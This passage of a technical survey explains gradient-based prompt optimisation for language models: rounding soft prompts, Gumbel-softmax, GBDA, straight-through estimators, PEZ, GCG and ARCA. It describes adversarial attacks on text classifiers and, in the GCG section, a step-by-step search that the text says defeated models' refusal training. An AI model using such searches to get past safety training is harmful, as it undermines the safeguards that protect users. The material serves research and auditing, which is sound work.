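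*Prompt Waywardness* explains that, if "nearest" means the smallest distance, each token is surrounded by a region of points closer to it than to any other token. A soft prompt can be anywhere in that region and still round to the same token. The network's many layers can turn small differences within the region into large differences in output. The toy example has the same structure.

| Token | Loss at the token | Lowest loss among points that round to it |
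|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 |
| C | 9 | 0 |

Each of the three tokens has a nearly perfect point in its region, but the best point in the lowest-loss token's region is worse than the best points in the other two. Ranking the tokens by the best point near each one would therefore put them in the wrong order.

### Why the nearest token can be a bad one

Token embeddings are extremely sparse in the space the optimiser explores. GPT-2's smallest version has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Just 16 of those numbers have 65,536 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, more than the number of tokens. Most regions of the space are therefore empty, and the loss does not make gradient descent stop near a token.

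Baeumel's average similarity of 0.124 suggests that the optimised inputs were no closer to real words than random vectors would be. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given word is typically around 0.036 in size. If the words' directions were independent, the highest of 30,522 such cosines would be about 0.15. That figure is rough because BERT's word embeddings are not fully independent.

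Distance also gives every direction equal importance, while the loss may change much faster in some directions than in others. At a smooth minimum p*, the slope is zero, so the rise in loss at a nearby point v depends on the curvature:

L(v) − L(p*) ≈ ½ (v − p*)ᵀ H (v − p*).

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. In the toy example it has 2 for x, 18 for y and zeros elsewhere, and the formula is exact. A displacement in y raises the loss nine times as much as an equal displacement in x. C is off by 1 in y, which adds 9 to the loss, while B is off by 2 in x, which adds 4. Using H to measure distance, instead of straight-line distance, would therefore select B.

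This correction is difficult to use on a language model. The approximation holds only near the optimum, and typical tokens are far from it. The matrix H also links the positions of a prompt, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens chosen elsewhere. Rounding each position separately ignores these links. For 12 positions and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, H has about 2.4 billion entries.

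A further problem is that training on text evaluates the model only at token embeddings. Two networks that agree on every token sequence have the same training loss, even if they differ elsewhere. In the toy example, the function 10 − 2.2x + 0.6y gives 10 at A, 4 at B and 9 at C, the same as the original loss, but it has no minimum at (1, 1) or anywhere else. Descending it from A eventually leads away from all the tokens, with B the nearest. The losses on text therefore don't determine the continuous optimum or the rounded answer.

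Real training constrains the network somewhat more than this suggests, because the embeddings move during training and smooth functions cannot change arbitrarily fast over short distances. But neither fact determines how the network behaves across the large gaps between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues also reduced the vectors to two dimensions for plotting and found that the optimised inputs and the words occupied separate areas.

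Finally, the choice of nearest token depends on how one measures closeness. The studies in this area variously use straight-line distance, cosine similarity and the dot product. For an optimised vector p and a token embedding v,

‖p − v‖² = ‖p‖² − 2 p · v + ‖v‖².

The first term is the same for every token, so distance favours a high dot product but penalises long embeddings. The dot product alone has no such penalty and tends to favour long embeddings. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths. All three measures rank tokens identically if every token embedding has the same length, but otherwise they can disagree.

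At (1, 1) in the toy example, C is the closest token by both distance and cosine similarity (0.95, against 0.89 for B). B has the largest dot product, with 4 against 3 for C. B is the right answer, but only by luck, because a token added at (4, 4) would have a dot product of 8 and be chosen instead, with a loss of 90. Rounding a token's own embedding by dot product may not even give back that token, since C's embedding scores 5 with both C and B. Khashabi and colleagues used squared distance to pull their prompts towards a text but the dot product to round them, so their training and rounding rules could disagree.

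### Tokens near the centre of the cloud

Some tokens turn out to be nearest far more often than others. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, noticed this while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models. Most clusters contained related words, but the same few strange tokens kept appearing as the nearest to the clusters' average positions, including the " SolidGoldMagikarp" of the title. These tokens rarely belonged to those clusters.

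The explanation was that many of the strange tokens lie close to the average position of all the tokens, which Rumbelow and Watkins compare to the centre of mass of a cloud. In GPT-J, an open model with the same basic vocabulary as GPT-2, these strange tokens are only about 0.06 from this centre, while the average token is 1.00 from it. A point 0.4 from the centre is therefore at least 0.6 from any token at the average distance but at most about 0.46 from one of these strange tokens, so the strange token is closer whatever direction the point lies in.

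Cluster centres have this problem because averaging moves points towards the centre. The average of four vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other has a length of 0.5. An optimised embedding that blends several unrelated tokens can also end up near the centre, and rounding by distance will then return a token unrelated to any of them. Rounding by dot product has the opposite bias, because a token whose embedding is surrounded by others on every side can never have the highest score.

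*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), reports that the strange tokens are also near the centre in the smallest GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2, they tend to be as far from the centre as possible, and common words such as "It" and "That" are closest. The tokens that rounding favours therefore vary even between models of the same family that share a vocabulary.

The follow-up also reports that the strange tokens were among the nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, of almost any token. A reader identified this as hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to be near neighbours of very many others. If the embeddings are not centred on zero, they all share a common component. A token near their centre consists mostly of that component, so it is somewhat similar to every other token.

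The strange tokens' embeddings probably ended up where they did because the tokens were rare or absent in the training text. The vocabulary came from a broader collection of web text than the one used for training, and it included usernames and fragments of shop websites. A comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traces several of the names to a forum where people post consecutive numbers. Training gives no useful signal about the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the text. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that such embeddings may have stayed near their random starting values, and that different starting values could explain why the largest GPT-2 differs.

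Models also handle these tokens poorly as inputs. Given three examples of repeating a string, GPT-J repeated all 100 ordinary words but only 17 of 85 strange tokens. An optimiser that rounds to one of these tokens has chosen an input that the model barely learned to process. To avoid such results in their own prompt search, Rumbelow and Watkins added a penalty and forced embeddings to stay close to tokens during the optimisation, instead of rounding once at the end.

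### What an off-vocabulary optimum shows about a model

Every sequence of tokens is also a sequence of embeddings, so the best free embeddings must do at least as well as the best text prompt. Their loss is therefore a lower bound on the loss of any text prompt. Li and Liang make this point in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), where they rank methods by how much they can express. Their own method, prefix-tuning, can express still more because it also sets the activations at every later layer, and it performed much better than embeddings alone. The bound is guaranteed only for the best possible embeddings, which gradient descent may not find. It can also be loose, as in the toy example, where the bound is 0 but every token has a loss of at least 4.

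A free embedding can hold far more information than a token. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a one-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,257 can produce at most 50,257 different outputs. There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, so a one-token prompt can produce almost none of them. A free embedding has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies the extreme case, token cramming, in which one optimised embedding has to encode the full content of an arbitrary sequence. Rounding such an embedding to a token would leave less than 16 bits of information, the amount needed to identify one vocabulary entry.

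This makes it hard to tell how much of a soft prompt's success comes from the model. A prompt of 100 vectors for the largest T5 contains 409,600 numbers, all fitted to labelled examples. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and token prompts on transformers and recurrent networks. Soft prompts could be very effective even in untrained networks, because they manipulated activations in ways that tokens could not. An untrained network has no knowledge of a task for a prompt to draw out. High accuracy with a soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model already knew how to do the task, and even weaker evidence that some text would make it do so.

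The result doesn't imply that pretrained knowledge is irrelevant. Lester's soft prompts worked much better on larger models, and a single vector sufficed for the largest. The vector has the same role in every model, so the improvement must come largely from the models themselves. Comparing the same soft-prompt method on trained and untrained copies of a network would separate the prompt's contribution from that of pretraining better than measuring accuracy on the trained model alone.

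Baeumel and colleagues argue that words are unfaithful explanations of what a single neuron encodes, because the best word reached only about 3% of the activation produced by an optimised embedding that did not have to match a token. But BERT receives only token embeddings when it processes text, so activations that no text can cause have no effect on its predictions. A neuron that reaches 1.3 for one set of words and stays near 0 for the rest still distinguishes those words, even if some artificial vector would drive it to 42. The experiment also used one word at a time, so it could not detect neurons that respond to phrases.

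Baeumel and colleagues suggest that their optimised inputs may be adversarial, like the fine-grained noise that appears when researchers visualise image neurons without constraints. They propose penalties that pull the inputs towards the part of the embedding space where words lie, and report early signs that this makes the inputs more similar to word embeddings. With such a penalty, the optimisation searches for what activates a neuron near real text rather than what could activate it in principle. This is more useful for understanding a model's behaviour on text, although the model can still respond very differently to a point near a word than to the word itself.

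## 2021 to 2023: replacing tokens with mixtures and projecting back

Rounding free embeddings only at the end works badly, largely because the optimisation never evaluates an actual token until it is over. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried two ways of bringing the vocabulary into the optimisation. One replaces each token with a set of weights over the vocabulary and runs gradient descent on the weights. The other keeps a free embedding but moves it to the nearest token at every step before computing the gradient. Both are relaxations, meaning they replace the choice of one token with a continuous quantity that gradient descent can adjust.

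### Weights over the vocabulary

Suppose each position in the input has one non-negative weight for every token, and the weights at each position sum to 1. The set of all such weightings is called the simplex. With three tokens, it is a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one token, so the corners are the one-hot vectors, and every other point is a mixture.

Poerner and colleagues had kept such weights valid with a softmax. Gradient descent then adjusts unrestricted numbers θⱼ (also called logits), and a step at one position goes as follows:

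1. Compute the weights by softmax, pⱼ = exp(θⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(θₖ/T), where T is the temperature.
2. Feed the model the weighted average of the embeddings, Σⱼ pⱼEⱼ, and compute the loss.
3. Run a backward pass to get the input gradient g. The slope for token j's weight is sⱼ = Eⱼ · g.
4. Update each logit by θⱼ ← θⱼ − η (pⱼ/T)(sⱼ − s̄), where η is the step size and s̄ is the weighted average of all the slopes.

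A token gains weight if its slope is lower than the average. But the update is also multiplied by the token's current weight, pⱼ, so a token with a tiny weight gains very slowly, however low its slope is.

Exponentiated gradient descent doesn't have this factor. It multiplies the weights themselves and then rescales them to sum to 1:

pⱼ ← pⱼ exp(−η sⱼ) / Σₖ pₖ exp(−η sₖ).

The weights stay positive automatically, and a rare token's weight grows by the same percentage as a common one's if their slopes are equal. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero, so every weight has to start above zero. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) used this rule to write text that meets conditions such as formality, and started with equal weights on all tokens.

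In the toy example, equal weights give the embedding (1.33, 1), where the loss is 0.11, far below the loss of 4 for the best single token, B. The input gradient there is (0.67, 0), so the slopes for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 0.67. One exponentiated step with η = 0.1 changes their weights to 0.363, 0.297 and 0.340. This lowers the loss to 0.059 but leaves B with the least weight.

### The best token can have the smallest weight

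If the search continues, it ends at the mixture 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.4C. The embedding is then

0.4 (0, 0) + 0.2 (3, 1) + 0.4 (1, 2) = (1, 1),

and the loss is 0. No other weighting gives this point. B has the smallest weight, and keeping the token with the largest weight means choosing between A and C, whose losses are 10 and 9.

The weights specify how to mix the tokens to reach a point, and they don't rank the tokens. A and C each have a large weight because their errors in y cancel, while a small weight on B corrects x. Their large weights don't mean that A or C would work alone.

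The discretisation error is therefore 9 or 10 here. Even B has a loss of 4, so a better way of choosing the token could reduce the error by only 5 or 6.

Lowering the temperature during the search doesn't by itself change the best solution. A low temperature concentrates the softmax on one token when the logits are fixed, but the search can rescale them to compensate. Setting θⱼ = T log pⱼ gives the weights pⱼ at any temperature T. Lowering the temperature after the search instead changes the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44 at T = 0.5, which widens the gap between B and the other two tokens.

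### Adding noise so that mixtures stop working

The Gumbel-softmax, the version that worked for Poerner and colleagues, adds random noise that the search can't cancel. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) proposed it independently. Both were about training networks that make random discrete choices internally, not about prompts.

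The noise has a particular form. For each token, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log u). If we add this to log pⱼ and pick the token with the highest total, we pick token j with probability exactly pⱼ. This is called the Gumbel-max trick. It separates the randomness from the weights, but picking the highest total still blocks the gradient. As Maddison and colleagues point out, the derivative of that choice is 0 everywhere except at the points where the winner changes, and there it is undefined. Both papers therefore replace the choice with a softmax:

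yⱼ = exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/T).

For example, suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the noise happens to be −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37.

| Token | Weight | Log weight plus noise | Sample at T = 1 | Sample at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.10 | 0.18 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.11 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

B has the largest weight in this draw at either temperature. At the lower one, the model receives almost exactly B's embedding, so the loss is close to B's real loss.

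The search now minimises the average loss over many such samples, and at a low temperature this changes which weights are best. With weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the samples are mostly close to single tokens, so their average loss is close to 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, even though the average embedding has a loss of 0. Putting all the weight on B gives 4, which is the lowest possible average once every sample is a single token.

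The same reasoning implies that some sequence of single tokens is optimal when there are several positions, but gradient descent may not find it. If an improvement requires two tokens to change together, as with "Statue of", the search can get stuck before either token's weight becomes large.

Low temperatures also make the gradients more variable. With only two tokens, the slope of a token's sampled weight y with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y)/T. If the noisy logits differ by 1, this slope is 0.20 at T = 1 but only about 0.0005 at T = 0.1. If they are equal, it is 0.25 at T = 1 and 2.5 at T = 0.1. So at low temperatures most samples give almost no gradient, and a few give a very large one. Jang and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of gradient variance, which is large at low temperatures and small at high ones. To manage it, they usually start at a high temperature and gradually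 lower it to a small value above zero.

Maddison and colleagues explain that when the temperature T is too high, a relaxed choice among n options can carry far more information than the log₂ n bits of a discrete choice, so optimisation may favour points in the interior of the simplex. They call the resulting loss of performance an integrality gap, which is the same as the discretisation error. They prove that the density of the samples has no peak in the interior if T is at most 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.00002 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

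The condition is stricter than necessary. In their experiments, the best temperature was 1 for choices among four options and 2/3 for choices among eight, and they say that temperatures well above the bound also work for larger n. But a vocabulary has far more than eight options, so these results don't tell us what temperature to use for prompts.

### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied the Gumbel-softmax to whole texts. Its method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), looks for small changes to a text that make a classifier mislabel it. GBDA optimises a table of logits, with one row per position and one column per token, which defines a probability distribution over texts.

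The search starts from the original text. The original tokens' logits start at 12 or 15, and all others start at 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a temperature of 1, a logit of 12 gives the original token 76% of the weight and 15 gives it 98%, with the rest shared among the other 50,256 tokens. In each of 100 steps, GBDA draws 10 noisy mixtures with the Gumbel-softmax, computes the loss and updates the logits with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. This rescaling probably matters a lot, because plain gradient descent through the softmax would hardly change the logits of tokens with such small weights.

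The loss has three terms:

loss = attack loss + λ₁ × fluency penalty + λ₂ × (1 − similarity to the original).

The attack loss reaches zero once a wrong label scores higher than the right one by a set margin. The fluency penalty is higher for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The similarity term compares the new text with the original using a language model's internal vectors, which depend on context. Mixtures allow any penalty with a gradient to be added to the loss, whereas a search by word replacement normally has to restrict its candidates in advance.

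The fluency penalty itself has to work on mixtures. For each position i, it uses

−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log q(j | the mixtures before i),

where pᵢⱼ is token j's weight at position i and q is the language model's prediction. For ordinary text this is the usual negative log-probability. For a mixture, though, the language model is judging an input unlike anything it saw in training, so its opinion may be unreliable. In examples from Guo and colleagues, removing the penalty produced many more nonsensical words.

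After the optimisation, GBDA draws tokens from the learned weights and tests the resulting text. Some draws fail because the relaxed loss only approximates the real one, so GBDA keeps drawing until the classifier makes a mistake or it reaches 100 draws. In the toy example, each draw from the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 has a 20% chance of giving B, so ten draws would have an 89% chance of finding it at least once.

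Longer texts are harder because GBDA draws each position independently. Suppose the first of two positions gives equal weight to "New" and "Los", and the second gives equal weight to "York" and "Angeles". Half the draws will then be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The penalties discourage such weights, but the distribution cannot make one choice depend on the other.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 texts per task. The table shows the accuracy of two of the three models before and after the attack.

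| Task | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% → 2.9% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

These accuracies show that the search finds successful texts, but they don't measure how well the mixtures convert to tokens. If each draw had only a 3% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of 100 draws would still fool it about 95% of the time. So accuracy could be this low even if most draws had a large discretisation error.

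Some of the successes may also mean less than they appear to, because the edit may change the correct answer as well as the classifier's. In one published example, GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" in a sentence about whether a value exists, which plausibly changes the correct answer. The similarity term is only a penalty, so it can't rule out such changes.

The learned distribution could also be used to attack other models. When Guo and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 draws per text on BERT, BERT's accuracy on news fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 draws. BERT-Attack, an earlier method that proposes word replacements without using gradients, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries. On Yelp reviews, GBDA reduced accuracy to 2.6% with 43 draws, and BERT-Attack to 5.1% with 273 queries. The comparison is fair if only queries to the attacked model matter, but it leaves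 out the 1,000 noisy mixtures that GBDA first runs forwards and backwards through GPT-2. In total, a typical GBDA attack took about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack.

The tokens that GBDA draws can change when they are converted to text and tokenised again, so the model may read a different sequence from the one GBDA optimised. For example, a draw may contain "jui" followed by "cy", but the tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". The mismatch affected about 2% of tokens and made little difference to the results, all of which Guo and colleagues computed after converting to text and back.

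GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, because its table has a fixed number of positions. *SPARTA* (2025), which still used GBDA as a baseline, describes this as GBDA's main limitation. The table also needs about 5 million logits for a 100-token text with GPT-2's vocabulary, even though a successful attack usually changes only a few tokens.

### Straight-through gradients

A method can also feed the model a real token and use the gradient as if it had fed a mixture, instead of making mixtures more like tokens. This technique is called the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They were training neurons whose output jumps between 0 and 1 at a threshold, so its derivative is 0 almost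 everywhere. The estimator treats the threshold as the identity function during the backward pass.

For token weights, software can do this in one line:

ŷ = one-hot(largest weight in p) + p − stop(p).

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. On the forward pass, the last two terms cancel, so the model receives an exact one-hot vector. On the backward pass, only the middle term has a derivative, so the gradient passes straight to p. In early experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that feeding the mixtures directly to the model converged slowly, so they used this formula instead, combined with exponentiated gradient descent. They ran 100 steps and kept the text from whichever step satisfied the most constraints.

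*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some authors use the term for this crude replacement of the derivative, while others use it for an estimator they derive from a model of random binary neurons.

Every loss is now computed on valid text, but the gradient is biased, meaning that it differs from the true gradient even on average. In the toy example, suppose the search draws tokens with equal probability and averages the straight-through gradients.

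| Token | Token's loss | Average straight-through slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 0.67 |

The true slope of the average loss with respect to a token's probability is that token's loss, so descent should move probability towards B, but the straight-through slopes move it away. As in HotFlip, the gradient at one token is a poor guide to the loss at tokens that far away.

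Bengio and colleagues describe the straight-through estimator as clearly biased. They say it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not necessarily with more layers. A language model has dozens of layers between the choice of token and the loss. Maddison and colleagues add that nobody had shown straight-through gradients to be the gradients of any loss function. Gumbel-softmax gradients are also biased for the discrete problem, but they are correct on average for the relaxed one.

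A biased gradient estimate may still be better than a noisy one. When Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier that switched parts of itself on and off, the straight-through version had the lowest test error, 1.39%, against 1.87% to 1.96% for the three other estimators they studied. But *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator, found that it clearly beat straight-through gradients on some tasks, and took this as a sign that unbiased estimators are more reliable.

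Jang and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully support that view. They trained networks that make 20 internal choices, each among 10 options, to draw the lower half of a handwritten digit given the upper half, and to model whole digits. Lower scores are better.

| Estimator | Completing a digit | Modelling whole digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score function (unbiased, very noisy) | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp (unbiased, less noisy) | 63.0 | 107.0 |
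| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through with Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

The networks made hard choices during the final evaluation, so these scores include any discretisation error. The plain Gumbel-softmax scored best on both tasks, despite feeding mixtures forward during training. MuProp beat the ordinary straight-through estimator on one task and lost to it on the other. It's unclear how much of this carries over to prompts, because network training can adapt the weights to the estimator while a prompt search works with a fixed model, and ten options are much easier to explore than 50,000.

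The fourth row is a hybrid that feeds a one-hot vector forward but differentiates through the Gumbel-softmax sample, so its temperature affects only the gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same construction to fit simulations in which each step picks one reaction. It notes that higher temperatures still give smoother gradients that approximate the discrete process less well.

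### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, applied the straight-through idea to embeddings. A hard prompt is one made of tokens, in contrast to a soft prompt, and their method is called PEZ. It stores a continuous copy P of the prompt's embeddings, which starts at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. Each step has three parts:

1. Project every vector in P to the nearest token embedding, which gives a valid prompt P′.
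2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient g of the loss at P′.
3. Apply the gradient to the stored copy, P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

After the last step, PEZ projects P once more and returns the tokens.

Earlier methods also projected during the optimisation, but they discarded the continuous position after each projection. Their update was P ← projection of (P − γg), so every step began at a token. If a step is too short to reach another token's region, the projection undoes it and the next step repeats it.

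In the toy example, this happens to the step from A to (0.02, 0.18) with γ = 0.01. The search leaves A only if γ is above about 0.066, and then it jumps to C. Above about 0.069, it jumps back to A, and so on. No step size takes it from A to B.

PEZ keeps the 0.02 and the 0.18. While the projected token is A, the gradient doesn't change, so every step adds the same amount. After seven steps the copy is at (0.14, 1.26), which is closer to C than to A, and the token changes. The gradient at C pushes the copy straight down, so the token soon changes back. But each step at A also moves the copy 0.02 to the right, and the steps at C don't reverse this. After about 150 steps the copy is close to (1.5, 0.5), which is equally far from all three tokens, and it projects to B for the first time.

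The search doesn't stay at B, because the gradient there pushes the copy back to the left. From then on it keeps visiting all three tokens, in proportions of about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which are the weights of the optimal mixture. The proportions match because the copy can only stay in the same area if its steps cancel out over time, and for this loss they cancel when the average of the visited embeddings is (1, 1). If the search returns the token it holds at the end, it returns A or C about four times in five, but if it records the loss at every step, it can return B.

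Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Rounding those weights after every update had worked worse than storing a continuous version and letting small updates accumulate. This accumulation also averages out noise when each gradient comes from a small batch of examples.

### What PEZ achieved

The first experiments searched for text that describes a picture, using 100 images from each of four collections. CLIP, a pair of networks, turns images and text into comparable vectors, and the loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the target image's. After 3,000 steps, Wen and colleagues gave each eight-token prompt to an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and used a larger CLIP model to score how similar the new image was to the target.

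| Method | Web images | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| The same, with added noise | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| PEZ | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Soft prompt | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ beat both other token methods in every collection, but led the better one by less than 0.01. It beat soft prompts by much more, which is unexpected because soft prompts have more freedom. Stable Diffusion shares a text encoder with the CLIP model used for the search, yet free embeddings optimised with CLIP did not work well in Stable Diffusion. Requiring valid tokens seems to have kept the search from exploiting inputs that do well only on the original loss. Longer prompts kept lowering the loss but did not always improve the images, and 16 tokens generalised best.

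For text classification, Wen and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to optimise ten tokens to place before each text, then tested them on the same model. Soft prompts performed far better than these tokens.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after every step | 87.56% | 74.36% | 87.75% |
| The same, with added noise | 88.33% | 74.62% | 87.42% |
| PEZ without a fluency penalty | 88.12% | 77.06% | 87.70% |
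| Soft prompt | 93.35% | 92.76% | 94.65% |

PEZ had a clear lead over the other token methods only on news. With the fixed template and no optimised tokens, the model scored 80.84% on film reviews and 58.34% on news. PEZ improved on each of these scores by a little over half as much as the soft prompt did. We can't tell how much of the remaining gap between PEZ and the soft prompt was unavoidable, because nobody knows the accuracy of the best ten-token prompt.

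The step sizes for PEZ varied less, from 0.1 to 0.5. The methods that project after every step needed step sizes between 1 and 10, and their best value depended heavily on the model. This fits the toy example, where a search that projects after every step either stays in place or jumps.

Token prompts also work on other models. Prompts that PEZ found on GPT-2 Large with a fluency penalty raised the film-review accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times as large, from 58.72% to 72.39%. Prompts found by projecting after every step raised it to 65.28%. The fluency penalty made little difference to accuracy, since PEZ reached 71.72% without it. It also did not make the prompts fluent. They contained relevant words like "screenplay", but Wen and colleagues found no coherent English in the ten-token prompts from any of the methods.

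The token methods in these tables are fairly weak baselines. The one the paper calls AutoPrompt takes a gradient step and projects the result, without testing a list of candidates by their exact loss as Shin and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues left out the full version because it needs extra forward passes. Their results therefore support keeping a continuous copy rather than overwriting it with its projection, but they don't show whether either approach beats a search that uses its compute to test actual token swaps.

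## 2023: shortlisting swaps by gradient and choosing by exact loss

PEZ and the mixture methods run the model only a few times per step and rely on the gradient for the direction of each update. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the input gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on a few hundred of them and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), where they used it to defeat the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. But the algorithm works for any loss with a gradient, including the one Thompson and colleagues used to make "dog" the most probable next token.

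### One step of GCG

Suppose the target is "dog" and the prompt has 20 tokens, all random at the start. One step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the current prompt. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the lowest slopes.
3. Make a batch of candidates. Each is a copy of the prompt with one change: pick a position at random, then pick a replacement at random from that position's list.
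4. Run the model forwards on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new prompt.

Thompson and colleagues also had to reject any prompt containing the letters "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. With that rule, their extended version of GCG found a prompt containing "canine" that made "dog" about 100 times as probable as any other next token.

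*Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how models respond to nonsense prompts, used 20-token prompts, k = 256, 256 candidates per step and 1,000 steps. With the 32,000-token vocabulary used by Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) in *Prompts have evil twins*, which applies GCG to ordinary requests, a 20-token prompt has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 possible swaps. Shortlisting 256 tokens per position cuts these to 5,120, and each step tests 256 of them. Including the run that gives the gradient, a step takes 257 forward passes and one backward pass, about 2,500 times fewer forward passes than testing every swap. All 1,000 steps take 257,000 forward passes, less than half as many as testing every swap once.

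The random sample has only about a 5% chance of including the best swap on the shortlists, but a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 1%. Over hundreds of steps, a good swap each time is usually enough. The forward passes still make the method slow. Thompson and colleagues' 300-step runs each took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

The value of k determines how much the search depends on the slopes. If k covers the whole vocabulary, GCG becomes a random search over single swaps. If k is 1, the slopes determine the replacement at each position, and the exact losses determine only which position changes. Thompson and colleagues used k = 512 for readable prompts and k = 32 for attacks. In their rough experience, a lower k converged faster but gave much less fluent text.

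In the toy example, the search with k = 1 follows the linear estimate and moves from A to C. With k = 2, it also tests B and moves there instead, as in the earlier test of the top two candidates.

The next step undoes this if the program follows the published pseudocode literally. Both *Talking Nonsense* and *Prompts have evil twins* give pseudocode that always moves to the best candidate, even when the current prompt is better. At B the shortlist is A and C, so the search moves to C and then alternates between B and C. Accepting a worse prompt can help a search continue when no candidate improves on the current one, but the program should record the best prompt it has found and return it.

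### What GCG changed in AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt already shortlisted swaps by gradient and chose among them by exact loss, but each of its iterations tests the top k tokens at only one position. GCG draws its candidates from all positions. This adds no gradient computation, because one backward pass gives the gradient at every position.

The difference matters most when few positions have room for improvement. If only two of the 20 positions have a good swap, an AutoPrompt iteration at a random position has a 90% chance of finding nothing, while about 26 of GCG's 256 candidates will change one of those two tokens. But GCG tests only about 13 of the 256 tokens listed for each position, so it can miss a good replacement that AutoPrompt would have tried.

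### ARCA: searching for the prompt and the output together

A few months before GCG appeared, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) presented a related search called ARCA in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They designed it for auditors who know what kind of behaviour to look for but not the exact words. For example, an auditor might search for French prompts that a model continues in English, without choosing the prompt or the continuation in advance.

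Let x be the prompt, o the output and φ(x, o) a score for the behaviour. The task is to maximise φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o, where f(x) is the text the model produces if it always picks its most probable next token. That condition has no useful gradient, so ARCA maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

instead, where λ is a constant. If p(o | x) is above one half, the condition must hold, because every token in o then has a probability above one half and no alternative can beat it. Jones and colleagues found that the condition often held at much lower probabilities too.

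For the language task, the score φ added up how French each prompt token was and how English each output token was. Jones and colleagues also searched for rude outputs. A neural classifier worked poorly as the score there, because the optimiser returned texts that the classifier wrongly rated as rude, so they again scored each token separately.

ARCA goes through the positions of the prompt and output in turn. At each one, it ranks the vocabulary by an estimate, computes the exact objective for the top 32 tokens and keeps the best, much as AutoPrompt does. But AutoPrompt's estimate has a gap when the search can also change the output. Replacing output token i with a token v affects log p(o | x) through two terms:

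log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v).

The left-hand term includes how well v fits the text before it, and the right-hand term is how well the later tokens fit after v. The gradient at position i reflects only the later tokens, and for the last output token this part of the gradient is zero. A single forward pass gives the probability of every v, so ARCA computes the left-hand term exactly and uses a linear estimate only for the right-hand term.

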